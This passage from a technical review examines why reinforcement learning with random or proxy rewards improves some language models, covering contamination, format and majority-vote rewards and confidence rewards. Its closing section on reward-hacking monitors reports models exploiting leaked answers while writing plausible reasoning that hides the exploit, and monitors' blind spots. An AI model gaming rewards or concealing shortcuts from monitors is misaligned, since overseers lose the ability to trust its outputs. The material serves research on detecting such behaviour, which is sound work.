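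But more frequent code probably doesn't explain the whole gain. Suppose training changed only how often Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote code, and each method stayed as accurate as before. Going from 65% to 95% code would then add 0.30 × (60.9 − 28.0), or about 10 points, which is less than half of the 21.4-point gain on MATH-500. The rest would have to come from higher accuracy within each method, or from the model switching to code mainly on problems where code helps a lot.

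Shao and colleagues also changed the amount of code directly. When they made every response begin by announcing a Python solution, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained about 15 points without training, while the Llama models got worse. They then trained models with a reward for any response containing the word "python". Qwen2.5-Math-7B soon wrote code almost every time, and its accuracy rose. The same trigger made two models collapse in Egashira and colleagues' arithmetic experiment, because code was associated with wrong answers there and with correct ones in Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

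To discourage code, Shao and colleagues gave a reward only if a response met the original condition and contained no Python. The gain from the format reward disappeared, but the wrong-answer reward still raised the MATH-500 score. Code therefore seems to explain some of the gains but not all. This test can't be applied to a truly random reward, because withholding the reward from responses that contain Python makes it depend on the response.

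### Memorized test problems

MATH-500 comes from a dataset published in 2021, so its problems and solutions were online for years before Alibaba trained Qwen2.5. *Reasoning or Memorization?* tested whether models had memorized them by giving each model the first 60% of a problem and checking whether it could write the remaining 40% word for word.

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
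|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 33.7% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Minerva Math | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Given only the first 40% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest exactly for 39.2% of them. This is strong evidence of contamination, because Llama's scores suggest that a model can rarely guess the end of a problem it hasn't seen. Qwen's completion rate drops to zero on AIME 2025 and the 2025 version of LiveMathBench, which are newer than the model. It is also close to zero on Minerva Math, which dates from 2022, so models don't memorize every public test.

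The researchers also measured how often a model gave the right final answer when shown only 60% of a problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B did so 53.6% of the time and Llama3.1-8B 2.4%. This comparison is less informative than it looks, because Llama3.1-8B answered only 1.6% correctly when shown the whole problem, so it would have scored close to zero whether or not it had memorized anything. The completion rates don't have this weakness.

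Some of the memorized solutions that Qwen2.5 produced from partial problems included valid Python code, which suggests that its training data contained worked solutions in that form. When a model writes more code, it is therefore hard to tell whether it is using a better method or recalling more solutions.

### How the prompt lowers the starting score

Some of the improvement may not have required training. Qwen2.5-Math-7B is a base model, one not yet trained to hold conversations. *Reasoning or Memorization?* found that it performs much worse with its official chat template, the fixed text that wraps a question to mark it as part of a conversation. When it always chose the most likely next token, the model without further training solved 50.6% of MATH-500 with the template and 72.2% without it.

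Shao and colleagues' model started at 49.4% and reached about 70.8% after 300 steps of training with random rewards, close to the 72.2% it would have scored without the template. Training on correct answers raised it to about 78.5%, a gain of 29.1 points over the starting score but a gain of only about 6.3 points over the score without the template.

This explains how a model could have so much to gain, but not why random rewards would produce that gain. Qwen2.5-7B has an even larger gap, from 40.0% with the template to 67.6% without it, and random rewards did not close that gap. Instruction-tuned models have much smaller gaps. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct scores 82.2% with the template and 83.6% without, and training it with spurious rewards produced only marginal gains.

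### Arithmetic problems that nobody has seen

To remove contamination, the researchers built a set of problems called RandomCalculation. A program combines whole numbers from 0 to 100, and fractions, squares and cubes made from them, into expressions that take between 1 and 20 steps to evaluate. One five-step problem has the answer 8586.00036544592. A model rarely gets every digit right, so a reward of 0 or 1 would almost always be 0. For an answer a and a reference b, the researchers used

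$$r = 1 - 0.5\,\min(|a-b|,\,1) - 0.5\,\min\left(\frac{|a-b|}{|b|+\epsilon},\,1\right),$$

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. An answer that misses 8586 by one gets about 0.5, while an answer of zero gets almost nothing.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained on 700 problems and tested on another 300, once with five-step problems and once with ten-step problems. With correct rewards, it improved steadily and eventually beat the best of 16 attempts it had made before training. Random rewards produced small, unstable gains on five-step problems and very little gain on ten-step ones. An inverted reward, which favoured wrong answers, quickly ruined the model's performance.

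The researchers conclude that contamination, not mathematical strength, explains the gains on MATH-500. The experiment doesn't fully establish this, because RandomCalculation also tests a different skill. Its problems are long calculations with many decimal places, and writing code without running it doesn't make them easier. A model could fail to improve on RandomCalculation because the habits that help it on MATH-500 don't help there, even if it had memorized nothing.

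The paper also compares the models' responses before and after training using ROUGE-L, a score from 0 to 1 based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in order. After random-reward training, the score was 0.60 on MATH-500 but about 0.25 on RandomCalculation. Training on correct answers gave a slightly lower score on MATH-500, 0.56. The researchers take this as a sign that random rewards brought out memorized answers and not a reasoning style such as code. But most responses already contained code before training, so many would look much the same even if training increased the use of code. And two solutions to a textbook problem probably share more words than two long chains of decimals, even without memorization.

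### Where the memorized answers might come from

*Spurious Rewards Paradox* looks for memorization inside the model. One of its methods is activation patching, which copies internal signals from one run of a model into another to see which ones change the output. If copying the signals at one layer restores a memorized answer, that layer probably helps retrieve it. The paper argues that middle layers, around 18 to 20 of 28, retrieve the answer and that later layers adapt to the retrieved signal. It also reports experiments that intervene on individual neurons.

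This is better evidence than a correlation between contamination and improvement, because it comes from changing the model and observing the effect. But it only concerns particular gains on particular tests. According to *Probe with Participation Trophies*, the study treats smaller gains on LiveMathBench separately and tentatively attributes them to better formatting or to abilities the model had but seldom used. So even the study with the most detailed account of memorization does not attribute every improvement to it.

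### Do stronger models lose less?

Chen and colleagues propose that random rewards help models that are already accurate. They compare the rewards given to a group of responses with those a perfect verifier would have given. An accurate model writes few wrong answers, so few of the random rewards go to wrong answers.

Suppose a fair coin flip decides whether each of 16 rollouts is rewarded. A model that gets 12 right will, on average, have two wrong answers rewarded and six right answers unrewarded. For a weaker model that gets only four right, the averages are six wrong answers rewarded and two right answers unrewarded. Both models average eight reward errors, so the stronger one has an advantage only if rewarding a wrong answer does more harm than failing to reward a right one.

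Measuring the lost signal gives a similar result. With correct rewards, and leaving out the division by the standard deviation, each of the stronger model's 12 correct rollouts would have an advantage of 1 − 0.75 = 0.25, for a total of 3. The weaker model's four correct rollouts would have 0.75 each, which is also 3. Random rewards reduce both totals to zero on average. For n correct rollouts in a group of G, the loss is

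$$n\left(1 - \frac{n}{G}\right),$$

which is largest when half of the rollouts are correct. Above that point, stronger models do lose less, but so do weaker models below it.

A model can perform nearly as well as it would have after training on correct answers without improving on where it started. The argument can therefore explain why random rewards do less harm to a strong model, but some other process has to produce the improvement.

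The evidence for gains outside Qwen2.5-Math is more useful than the theory. Chen and colleagues report that random rewards improved models in the Llama and QwQ families, and conclude that contamination alone can't explain the gains. But their Llama model was R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which had extra training that made it better at reasoning. Ordinary Llama models had not benefited from random rewards, so this training may also have made random rewards more useful.

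However, the results from these two families don't settle the question about contamination. QwQ comes from Alibaba's Qwen team, so it may have been trained on much of the same data as Qwen2.5. R1-Distill-Llama-8B was trained on DeepSeek-R1 outputs, which may include solutions to common test problems. Chen and colleagues also ran most of their tests on MATH-500, the set that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete from memory.

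### Two checkpoints with the same training data

Training two models on the same responses can separate the effect of the model from the effect of the responses it writes. *Probe with Participation Trophies* does this with two checkpoints (saved versions) of OLMo-2-7B. The first is from the end of pre-training, after 3.9 trillion tokens of mostly web text. The second is from only 5 billion tokens later, early in mid-training, when developers switch to higher-quality text with more material about specific tasks.

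Each checkpoint wrote four responses to each of 500 arithmetic word problems, which a program had generated from templates. The researchers set the reward for each response by coin toss, then trained both checkpoints on both sets of responses, with the same rewards in the same order. They repeated this 16 times with new responses and coin tosses, and used another 200 generated problems as the test.

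| Checkpoint that wrote the responses | Checkpoint that trained on them | Start | Average at end | Best at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Pre-training | 2.5% | 3.1% | 9.5% |
| Pre-training | Mid-training | 13.5% | 18.0% | 80.0% |
| Mid-training | Pre-training | 2.5% | 5.4% | 14.0% |
| Mid-training | Mid-training | 13.5% | 27.2% | 57.0% |

Within each pair, the same wrong answers earned a reward and the same correct answers did not. The accuracy of the responses therefore can't explain why the mid-training checkpoint gained more on average. Chen and colleagues may still be right that accuracy matters in ordinary training, where each model learns from its own responses. The mid-training checkpoint did gain more from its own responses than from the other checkpoint's. The updates used no clipping, so the gains add to the evidence that random rewards can raise accuracy without it.

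The difference between the checkpoints is less clear than it looks from the best runs. When both learned from the pre-training checkpoint's responses, the mid-training checkpoint reached 80.0% in one run, but half of its runs ended at 11.5% or lower, below where it started. In nine of the 16 pairs, the pre-training checkpoint had the better change in score. Only one of the six planned statistical tests remained significant after correction for multiple testing. In that test, when both learned from the pre-training checkpoint's responses, the mid-training checkpoint's score changed by an average of 13.6 points in either direction, compared with 1.8 for the pre-training checkpoint.

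Scoring is a bigger problem. These models often answer a question, then make up another one and start answering that. The scoring program searches the whole output, so it can pick up a number from the wrong question. The pre-training checkpoint had the lower starting score, but when the researchers cut off each output where the model began a new question, that score rose from 2.5% to 41.5%, while the mid-training checkpoint's rose only to 14.5%.

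With this scoring, training lowered the pre-training checkpoint's average to 28.8% or 21.2% and raised the mid-training checkpoint's to 38.4% or 39.3%, depending on whose responses each learned from. The two checkpoints still responded very differently to the same data, but the pre-training checkpoint no longer looks unresponsive. It started out better than the mid-training checkpoint and got worse, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that accurate models benefit most. The researchers report this scoring rule only as a check and have not validated it.

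### Reachability

The paper's explanation is that models differ in what further training can bring out of them, which it calls reachability. Let θ₀ be the starting model, B a training budget and 𝒜 a set of allowed training procedures. Reachability is then the best average accuracy that any of these procedures can produce within the budget:

$$\text{Reach}_B(\theta_0) = \sup_{A \in \mathcal{A}} \mathbb{E}\big[\text{accuracy after training } \theta_0 \text{ with } A\big].$$

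The average is over the random choices made in training. Nobody can try every procedure, but the average result of training on random rewards gives a lower bound. A single excellent run doesn't give a lower bound, although several of the paper's graphs show the best run for each checkpoint.

A model's current accuracy can be misleading about how much training will improve it. Two early OLMo 2 checkpoints both solved 3.5% of the arithmetic problems, but after training with correct rewards, the best of four runs reached 8.5% from the earlier checkpoint and 55.0% from the later one. The later model had evidently learned something that its answers did not yet show. Each of its four runs did better than the matching run from the earlier checkpoint, though four pairs are too few for a conventional significance test to confirm the difference.

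The researchers trained 37 OLMo 2 checkpoints in this way, with four runs on correct rewards and eight on random ones for each. They describe three stages. Early in pre-training, the model is "dormant" and neither reward helps. Later it is "receptive", so that correct rewards help a great deal and random ones very little. In mid-training it becomes "autodidactic", or self-taught, and random rewards can also produce large gains. These are some of the checkpoints:

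| Checkpoint | Start | Average change, correct rewards | Average change, random rewards | Best run, random rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 34 billion tokens into pre-training | 0.5% | +0.4 | +0.5 | 2.0% |
| End of pre-training | 2.5% | +79.5 | +4.3 | 13.0% |
| 5 billion tokens into mid-training | 13.5% | +85.9 | +26.8 | 77.5% |
| 13 billion tokens into mid-training | 19.0% | +80.4 | −11.8 | 20.0% |
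| 50 billion tokens into mid-training | 20.5% | +78.9 | −6.7 | 23.5% |

The first three rows fit the three stages well, but the last two do not. Across the 12 mid-training checkpoints, the average change from random rewards ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points. It exceeded ten points at three checkpoints and was negative at four. The average across all 12 was about +3.7 points, slightly less than the +4.3 at the end of pre-training, which the paper counts as a weak response.

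Mid-training seems to change the spread of results more than the average. None of the 200 random-reward runs from pre-training checkpoints ended at 50% or higher, while 15 of the 96 from mid-training did. After mid-training, the model could improve a lot, but it could also decline by more than before.

Even the 15 successful runs depend on lenient scoring. Each problem includes an instruction to put the answer on a separate line with a marker. If the scoring program counts only answers in that form, all 15 runs fall below 50%, and 11 of them score zero. The improvement was real because the models gave correct numbers, but they had not become better at following the whole instruction.

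Results from other models partly support the stages. OLMo-3-7B responded to correct rewards before it responded to random ones. Random rewards had their largest effect late in mid-training, when they raised its average from 30.0% to 47.7% and four of eight runs gained more than ten points. SmolLM2-1.7B, a smaller model from another family, never reached the stage of responding to random rewards. At its last tested checkpoint, correct rewards raised it from 3.0% to as much as 78.0%, while no random-reward run passed 7.5%.

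### What the prompts contribute

Reachability also depends on the model's input during training. In the random-token experiment on the final OLMo 2 mid-training checkpoint, adding a mathematics instruction made scores change much more but didn't raise the average.

Real mathematics problems were no better. The average fell from about 20.5% to 14.0% with ordinary arithmetic questions, and to 15.6% with the same questions in scrambled word order. The best average, 23.3%, came from questions on unrelated subjects placed under the mathematics instruction. On the 16 random seeds shared by both conditions, the average was 10.3 points higher with these unrelated questions than with the ordinary arithmetic ones. This difference remained statistically significant after correction for the 18 tests in its group, but would not after correction for all 290 tests in the paper. Random rewards can therefore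 change how a model does mathematics even without a meaningful problem, and having one may not help.

The researchers repeated the random-token experiment on two other models, with eight runs for each kind of prompt. With the instruction, Qwen2.5-7B's average rose from 44.2% to 50.8%, and its best run reached 91.5%. Llama-3.1-8B's average fell from 25.5% to 16.6%, though one run reached 64.0%. Both models changed less without the instruction. There were too few runs to establish a difference in averages, but the best Llama run shows that a large gain is possible in that family too.

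Clay and colleagues found a similar effect with meaningful prompts. Random rewards improved Qwen2.5-Math when the training questions were about mathematics. When the prompts came from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, the model improved little on MATH and got worse on AMC. The model and reward were the same, so neither the model's initial strength nor its memorized answers can explain the difference alone. The mathematics prompts probably helped because they led the model to use its mathematical habits during training, so the updates could strengthen them.

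### What each explanation leaves out

Memorized test answers can't fully explain the OLMo 2 results, because a program generated the test problems and random rewards still produced large gains. But OLMo 2's mid-training data includes similar arithmetic questions, among them the training portion of GSM8K, a standard set of grade-school word problems. These questions could have taught the model a useful method that updates from random rewards sometimes strengthened.

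Seen this way, reachability is close to the idea that training amplifies existing habits, though the habits need not be common yet. But it measures a model's potential more than it explains where that potential comes from. If researchers infer that a model has high reachability from the fact that random rewards improved it, they can't then use reachability to explain the improvement. The shared-response experiment avoids this circular reasoning by showing that something about the model itself matters, but it doesn't identify what.

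There is good evidence that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had a habit of writing code to solve problems and had memorized problems from MATH-500. The chat template also left the model plenty of room to improve on that benchmark. No experiment has yet measured how much each of these factors contributed to its improvement.

| Explanation | Where random rewards should help | Results it does not cover |
|---|---|---|
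| Training strengthens a useful habit | Models whose most common method is also their most accurate | More frequent code accounts for only about 10 of the 21.4 points; wrong-answer rewards still help when code earns nothing |
| Training brings out memorized answers | Tests that were in the model's earlier training data | OLMo 2 gains on newly generated problems; Qwen2.5-7B has memorized part of MATH-500 but does not benefit |
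| Stronger models lose less | Models that already answer most problems correctly | Why accuracy rises at all; two checkpoints respond differently to identical responses and rewards |
| Some models have higher reachability | Later checkpoints, trained on prompts that call up relevant skills | Average losses at four of 12 mid-training checkpoints; which property of the model makes the difference |

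## Rewards that fit neither case cleanly

Researchers without an answer key often train models on a substitute reward, such as one for correct formatting, agreement with the majority answer, or confidence. These rewards all depend on the response, so a model can learn to earn them. Whether they also track correctness depends on the model's current responses, which change during training. Rewarding a common wrong answer can raise test scores too, even though the reward goes to incorrect responses.

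### Rewarding the format

A format reward checks an answer's form but not whether it is correct, so a model could earn the maximum by answering every question with `\boxed{0}`. In practice, the reward often helps. In *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length*, Xin, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B using a reward that checked only whether the answer was valid mathematical notation. For about 15 steps, accuracy rose as fast as it did with rewards for correct answers, and those steps accounted for roughly 85% of the total gain. The format-only run then levelled off.

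They also measured correct formatting and accuracy on MATH-500 after 100 training steps on similar problems. The last column is accuracy divided by the rate of correct formatting, assuming that a badly formatted response never counts as correct.

| Training | Well formatted | Correct | Correct, among well formatted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.3% | 61.7% | 70.7% |
| Format reward | 96.3% | 70.1% | 72.8% |
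| Correct-answer reward | 95.0% | 74.0% | 77.9% |

The format reward mostly increased the number of responses with an answer to grade. The quality of those answers improved by only two points, compared with seven for the correct-answer reward.

On the same assumption, all correct responses and 67% of incorrect ones passed the format check before training, which gives a J of 0.33. After training, 88% of incorrect responses passed and J was 0.12. The reward therefore carried some information about correctness at first but lost most of it as the model learned to format its answers. It also stopped producing updates from most groups. If 96.3% of responses are well formatted, about three quarters of groups of eight contain only well-formatted responses, so all their advantages are zero.

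A model trained this way gets the same reward for `\boxed{0}` as for a boxed solution. The reward therefore doesn't push the model to switch to `\boxed{0}`, but it also wouldn't correct any drift away from solving the problems.

Qwen2.5-Math had unusual room to improve by finishing its answers. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) reports that on MATH-500, as many as 40% of the 1.5B model's responses and 20% of the 7B model's ended in repetition, compared with about 2% for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. A response that repeats itself until it hits the length limit may never state an answer.

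Xin and colleagues' results differ between models in a way that fits this. On average over three tests, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 15.0 points with the format reward, compared with 16.4 with correct answers. A further-trained version of Llama-3.1-8B gained 11.7 points, compared with 20.0, and Mathstral-7B gained 4.1, compared with 9.3.

Adding a second feature to the reward can make it exploitable. Xin and colleagues tried a known scheme that adds a bonus proportional to length to the correct-answer reward. By step 54, 52.9% of responses were hitting the length limit, and accuracy had fallen sharply. A format reward with a length bonus that peaked at half the limit did much better, with an average score of 56.8%, compared with 53.0% for correct answers alone. Without clipping, the format reward still reached 55.0%, so a reward that depends on the response can change the model without clipping.

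### Rewarding a common wrong answer

Shao and colleagues rewarded Qwen2.5-Math-7B for matching wrong labels, and its MATH-500 score rose by 24.1 points. On every question whose label really was wrong, a correct response could not earn the reward and J was negative, so the formula from Rad and colleagues predicts that the model would unlearn the task.

One possible explanation is that the reward still favours complete, well-formed solutions. To match a common wrong answer, a response has to reach an answer, usually one that a serious attempt would produce. Suppose that out of 16 rollouts, six give the common wrong answer, three give the right one, three give other wrong answers and four never finish. The mean reward is 0.375. If the advantage is the reward minus this mean, without dividing by the standard deviation, the correct and unfinished rollouts each have an advantage of −0.375. But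 the 12 finished rollouts have an average advantage of +0.125, because six of them earned the reward.

Training on this group therefore makes the right answer less likely and finishing more likely. Finishing helps on every question, but the wrong answer usually doesn't help on the next one. Li and colleagues' work on shared parameters suggests that behaviour that earns the reward on most prompts should spread more easily than behaviour that earns it on one.

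Some evidence supports this account. *Reasoning or Memorization?* distinguishes a reward for one particular wrong answer from an inverted reward, which a model can earn with any incorrect response, including one that never finishes. The reward for a particular wrong answer raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500, while the inverted reward ruined its performance on newly generated arithmetic. These results fit the account, but they come from different tests.

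*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) provides a closer parallel. The researchers picked 32 questions on which Qwen3-1.7B-Base mostly settled on a wrong answer, with more than 40% of its sampled responses in agreement, and rewarded the model for matching its own majority answer. After 100 steps, the majority answer was wrong on every question, but the model's scores on AIME 2024 and AMC had risen.

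Finishing more answers can't easily account for everything, though. The wrong-answer reward beat the format reward by about ten points in Shao and colleagues' experiments, and a format reward selects for finished answers more directly. (They used different questions for the two rewards, so the comparison is rough.)

Some of the "wrong" labels may also have been right. *Checking the Checkers* describes a study in which Zhu and Kang built labels from a model's answers that had been marked wrong, and found that 16.4% were correct because the answer key was incomplete or the checker had missed an equivalent form. Training entirely on these labels lowered the model's MATH-500 score by 9.0 points and made it less likely than before training to find a right answer in several attempts.

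The effect also varies by model and subject. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports experiments that replaced some labels with the model's most common wrong answer. Qwen models kept their gains in mathematics and science with up to 70% of labels wrong, but both Qwen and Llama did worse on graph problems once half the labels were wrong. In mathematics, Llama's training reward was nearly the same however many labels were wrong, which suggests that it learned the wrong answers.

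None of these experiments directly tested whether finishing responses causes the gain. Such a test would reward common wrong answers while comparing only finished responses with each other. If the gain remained, finishing could not be the cause.

### How most labels can be wrong and most rewards right

A majority-vote reward uses the model's most common answer to a question as the label. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applied this reward to the test questions themselves, without their answers. For each question, it sampled 64 responses to choose the label and trained on 32 of them. Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024, and Llama-3.1-8B rose from 48.6% to 63.7% on MATH-500.

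At the start of the AIME run, only 37% of the labels were correct, but 92% of the rewards were. Zuo and colleagues call the reason a "lucky hit": a wrong answer that differs from a wrong label still gets a 0, as it should. Suppose the right answer to a question is 33, and the 32 responses are these:

| Answer | Responses | Reward from the vote | Reward it should get |
|---|---|---|---|
| 204 (the majority) | 3 | 1 | 0 |
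| 33 (the right answer) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 28 other wrong answers | 28 | 0 | 0 |

The label is wrong, but 28 of the 32 rewards, or 87.5%, are correct. All 32 would be correct if the label were. If 37% of questions have the correct label and the rest are like this one, the overall share of correct rewards is 0.37 + 0.63 × 0.875, or about 92%.

The example suggests that this high accuracy doesn't give the model a reliable signal, although Zuo and colleagues argue that it does. All three positive rewards go to a wrong answer, while the one correct response gets the same negative advantage as the 28 scattered ones. J is about −0.1. A verifier that rejected everything would be right on 31 of 32 responses but would give the model nothing to learn from. On AIME 2024, where the model started at 12.9%, such a verifier would be right about 87% of the time, so 92% is only about five points better than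 rejecting everything.

The benefit more likely comes from the 37% of questions where the majority vote gives the correct label, since on those it works as well as an answer key. What the model learns from these questions could then improve its votes on others. On another test, AMC, the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B reached a final average score more than 20 points above what majority voting had achieved before training.

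Another reason not to rely on reward accuracy is that which rewards are wrong seems to matter more than how many. *TRUER* (2026) uses a second language model to correct the rewards. In one of its runs on MATH-500, raising reward accuracy from 95.53% to 96.36% closed 67.6% of the gap between majority-vote training and training on correct answers. In a run on AMC with a different model, raising it from 74.84% to 89.22% closed only 38.5% of the gap.

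*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives this condition for a question with two possible answers: the majority of a large sample is right if each response is right more than half the time, and wrong if each is right less than half the time. In the second case, sampling more responses makes the majority less accurate. At 40% accuracy, a vote of three is right 35% of the time and a vote of nine 27%. With many possible answers, the right one can win with much less than half the votes if the wrong votes are spread across many different answers.

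Training then makes the result of the vote hard to reverse. *The Race Is Decided Early!* (2026) treats possible answers as competitors. If the leading answer has a share f of the responses, an update raises its logit (the score that determines its probability) in proportion to f(1 − f) and lowers every other answer's logit in proportion to f times that answer's share. The paper counts a question as decided once an answer reaches 95% probability. In the question sets that the researchers trained on for 300 steps, 1,792 questions were decided, and the answer later changed on none of them.

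Within a single batch, the same reward can therefore match a perfect verifier on questions where the most common answer is right and reward a wrong answer on questions where it isn't. An average score can hide what happens on the questions where a wrong answer is rewarded. *Checking the Checkers* reports that Lin and colleagues pooled results from three models trained this way and found that the models lost 21.6% of problems and newly learned 0.7%, while average accuracy stayed flat or rose.

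### Rewarding confidence

A confidence reward doesn't even need a vote. One version is the average negative entropy of the model's next-token distributions over a response y:

$$r(x,y) = -\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} H\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big).$$

Another, called self-certainty, measures how far each of those distributions is from giving every token the same probability. Both are higher when the model is more certain of the next token.

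With random rewards, entropy changes only through clipping or second-order effects. A confidence reward changes it directly. Chen and colleagues discuss an approximation for the change in entropy after one update:

$$\mathcal{H}(\pi_{\text{new}}) - \mathcal{H}(\pi_{\text{old}}) \approx -\,\text{Cov}\big(\log \pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x),\, A(x,y)\big).$$

If a coin toss decides the advantage A, the covariance between A and a response's probability is zero. If more probable responses get higher rewards, the covariance is positive and the model's entropy falls. Such a reward helps only if the model's most probable answers tend to be right.

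He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base separately on each of 25 MATH-500 problems, with a reward based on the log-probability of the response. On 22 of them, training made the model more confident but did not change whether its most likely answer was right. Two answers changed from wrong to right, and one from right to wrong.

They then trained the model on single problems where the most rewarded response was usually wrong, and tested it on two others. Its answers to both went from wrong to right. But these were the same two problems it had improved on when trained on them directly, so the result is weak evidence of how often such training helps elsewhere.

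A model can also raise its confidence without solving anything. Suppose the reward is higher when the average entropy per token is lower. If a 100-token solution averages 0.5 per token and the model adds 300 tokens of repetition at 0.02 each, the average drops to 0.14, so the reward rises although the answer is the same. If the reward is instead the probability of the whole response, shorter responses tend to score higher. With a probability of 0.9 per token, a ten-token response has a probability of 0.35 and a hundred-token response has one of about 0.00003.

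He et al. saw both kinds of behaviour. Models trained on either of two entropy rewards padded their responses with repetition, and those trained on total probability gave answers that were too short. Models trained on self-certainty did not collapse within one pass through the data, possibly because this reward pushes them less strongly towards the most likely tokens.

Self-certainty isn't a safe reward in longer runs. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, training on self-certainty with 1,024 questions eventually collapsed. Computing the score with the current model instead of a frozen copy seems to delay the problem. According to *Checking the Checkers*, Zhao and colleagues found that a model began to exploit a frozen scorer near step 100, while a scorer that was updated along with the model lasted the full 150 steps.

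### From early gains to collapse

He and colleagues also trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with majority votes on DAPO-17k, a set of about 17,000 mathematics questions. At first, its scores on three competition tests matched or exceeded those from training on correct answers. Later, the majority-vote reward kept rising while accuracy on the tests fell. They tuned the temperature, the mini-batch size, the number of rollouts and the penalty for moving away from the starting model, and nearly every setting still ended in decline. These are some of their majority-vote runs:

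| Model | Training questions | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base, most stable settings | About 17,000 | Collapse at around step 1,000 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | About 17,000 | Reward accuracy near zero by step 200 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | About 17,000 | Reward accuracy above 0.8 throughout |
| Llama-3.1-8B | About 17,000 | Collapse by step 40 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 32 or 128 | Stable for 600 steps |
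| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 512 or more | Training reward rises, reward accuracy falls |

*Checking the Checkers* reports that in one of He and colleagues' runs, reward accuracy dropped from about 0.80 to 0.48 over roughly 260 steps while the training reward kept rising. In a majority-vote run by Ye and colleagues, the share of correct rollouts fell from 44.0% to 2.4%, also while the training reward rose.

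Part of such a fall in reward accuracy is automatic. In the example with 32 responses, 87.5% of the rewards were right because the wrong answers were scattered. If training brings all 32 responses to 204, every reward is wrong. Once all responses to each question agree, wrong labels no longer produce any correct rewards, so reward accuracy equals the share of questions with a correct label. It could therefore fall from 0.80 to 0.48 without any label changing, if 48% of the labels were correct all along. A fall to nearly zero means that the majority answer has also become wrong on questions where it had been right. This can happen if the model gives the same answer to every question, which guarantees agreement without any mathematics.

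The results of Zuo and colleagues look so much better because they trained on few questions. AIME 2024 has 30 questions, and He and colleagues found that training on the 40 questions of AMC was stable too. They suggest that training on a few questions changes the model only locally. After 600 steps on 32 questions, the KL divergence between the model's output distribution and the original, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, was 0.057. With 512 questions, it was about twice as large.

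There may also be a simpler reason. Each step uses 32 questions, so a 32-question set is repeated in full at every step, and the model's sampled answers soon agree on every question. The advantages are then zero and training stops. With 16,384 questions, each one comes up only about once in 600 steps, so there is always new disagreement to train on, and a habit that produces agreement on any question keeps earning reward.

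A majority-vote reward can start out informative, become exploitable and end up constant, although the program that computes it never changes. It becomes exploitable when a rise in the training reward no longer comes from more correct answers. On a single question, this happens when a wrong answer becomes the most common one and remains so. Over a whole run, the sign is that accuracy on questions with known answers stalls or falls while the training reward keeps rising. Falling entropy and growing agreement don't show that this has happened, because both also occur while the model is improving.

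He et al. propose using the step at which reward accuracy drops below 1% to predict how much a model would gain from ordinary RLVR. Across seven models, that step ranged from 14 to 195, and models that reached it later tended to gain more. They describe the measure as needing no correct answers, but as defined it does need them, because they define reward accuracy by comparison with rewards based on the correct answers.

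## Why monitors for reward hacking miss drift under random rewards

When majority-vote training fails, the training reward keeps rising while accuracy falls, and a developer with some trusted test questions can spot the problem. Training on rewards assigned by coin toss can lower accuracy just as much, but the training reward doesn't rise. Monitors for reward hacking check for signs that a model has found a behaviour that earns more reward. If no behaviour earns more than any other, those signs don't appear, even if the model changes a great deal.

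### Monitors based on the reward

The simplest monitor tracks the training reward and raises an alarm if it jumps. The reward can jump because the model has found an exploit or because it has learned to solve the problems.

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that collecting more data from the same training run would not help a monitor detect reward hacking. They assume that the verifier accepts every correct response and possibly some wrong ones, and that the monitor sees the complete training record, including every prompt, response, verdict and gradient. Correctness affects training only through the verdicts, which are the same whether all the accepted responses are correct or some are wrong, so the record has the same distribution in both cases. A monitor that uses only this record is therefore equally likely to raise an alarm whether or not there is hacking.

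Useful monitors avoid this limit by using outside information. One kind compares the training reward with a trusted estimate of the true reward. *Checking the Checkers* describes a run in which the reward from a fine-tuned judge diverged from the trusted score near step 450. In another run, the whole reward came from a model that scores individual reasoning steps, and accuracy on grade-school math problems fell from 71% to 31%.

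Reward hacking widens the gap between training reward and accuracy on other tests, so a constant gap only shows that the verifier is lenient. With the weak unit tests in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, the training reward was 8.37 points too high, but accuracy on other tests hardly changed.

Programmers can look for the same gap in a single program by running hidden tests, since a program that cheats should pass the visible tests and fail the hidden ones. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for reward hacking in programming, found that hidden tests also flag honest programs that miss an unusual case. Some attempts at cheating fail even the visible tests, so checking only programs that pass them would overlook some hacking.

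### Monitors that search for an exploit

Another approach is to have a language model read the responses and look for cheating. This works best when the monitored model writes down what it is doing. In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025), Wang, Joshi and colleagues tested what happens when it doesn't. They trained models on mathematics problems with the correct answer disguised as a problem number. To identify hacks, they replaced that number with a wrong answer and checked whether the model still got the problem right. The models often wrote plausible reasoning that arrived at the planted answer after a mistake or an unexplained correction.

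The researchers therefore proposed a monitor called TRACE, which measures how much of its reasoning a model needs to earn the reward. TRACE cuts the reasoning off at several points, makes the model answer immediately, and records the average reward at each point. A model that gets the answer from the problem number earns the reward early, so the area under the curve of reward against reasoning length is large. TRACE flags a response if its area is larger than the average for the model before training.

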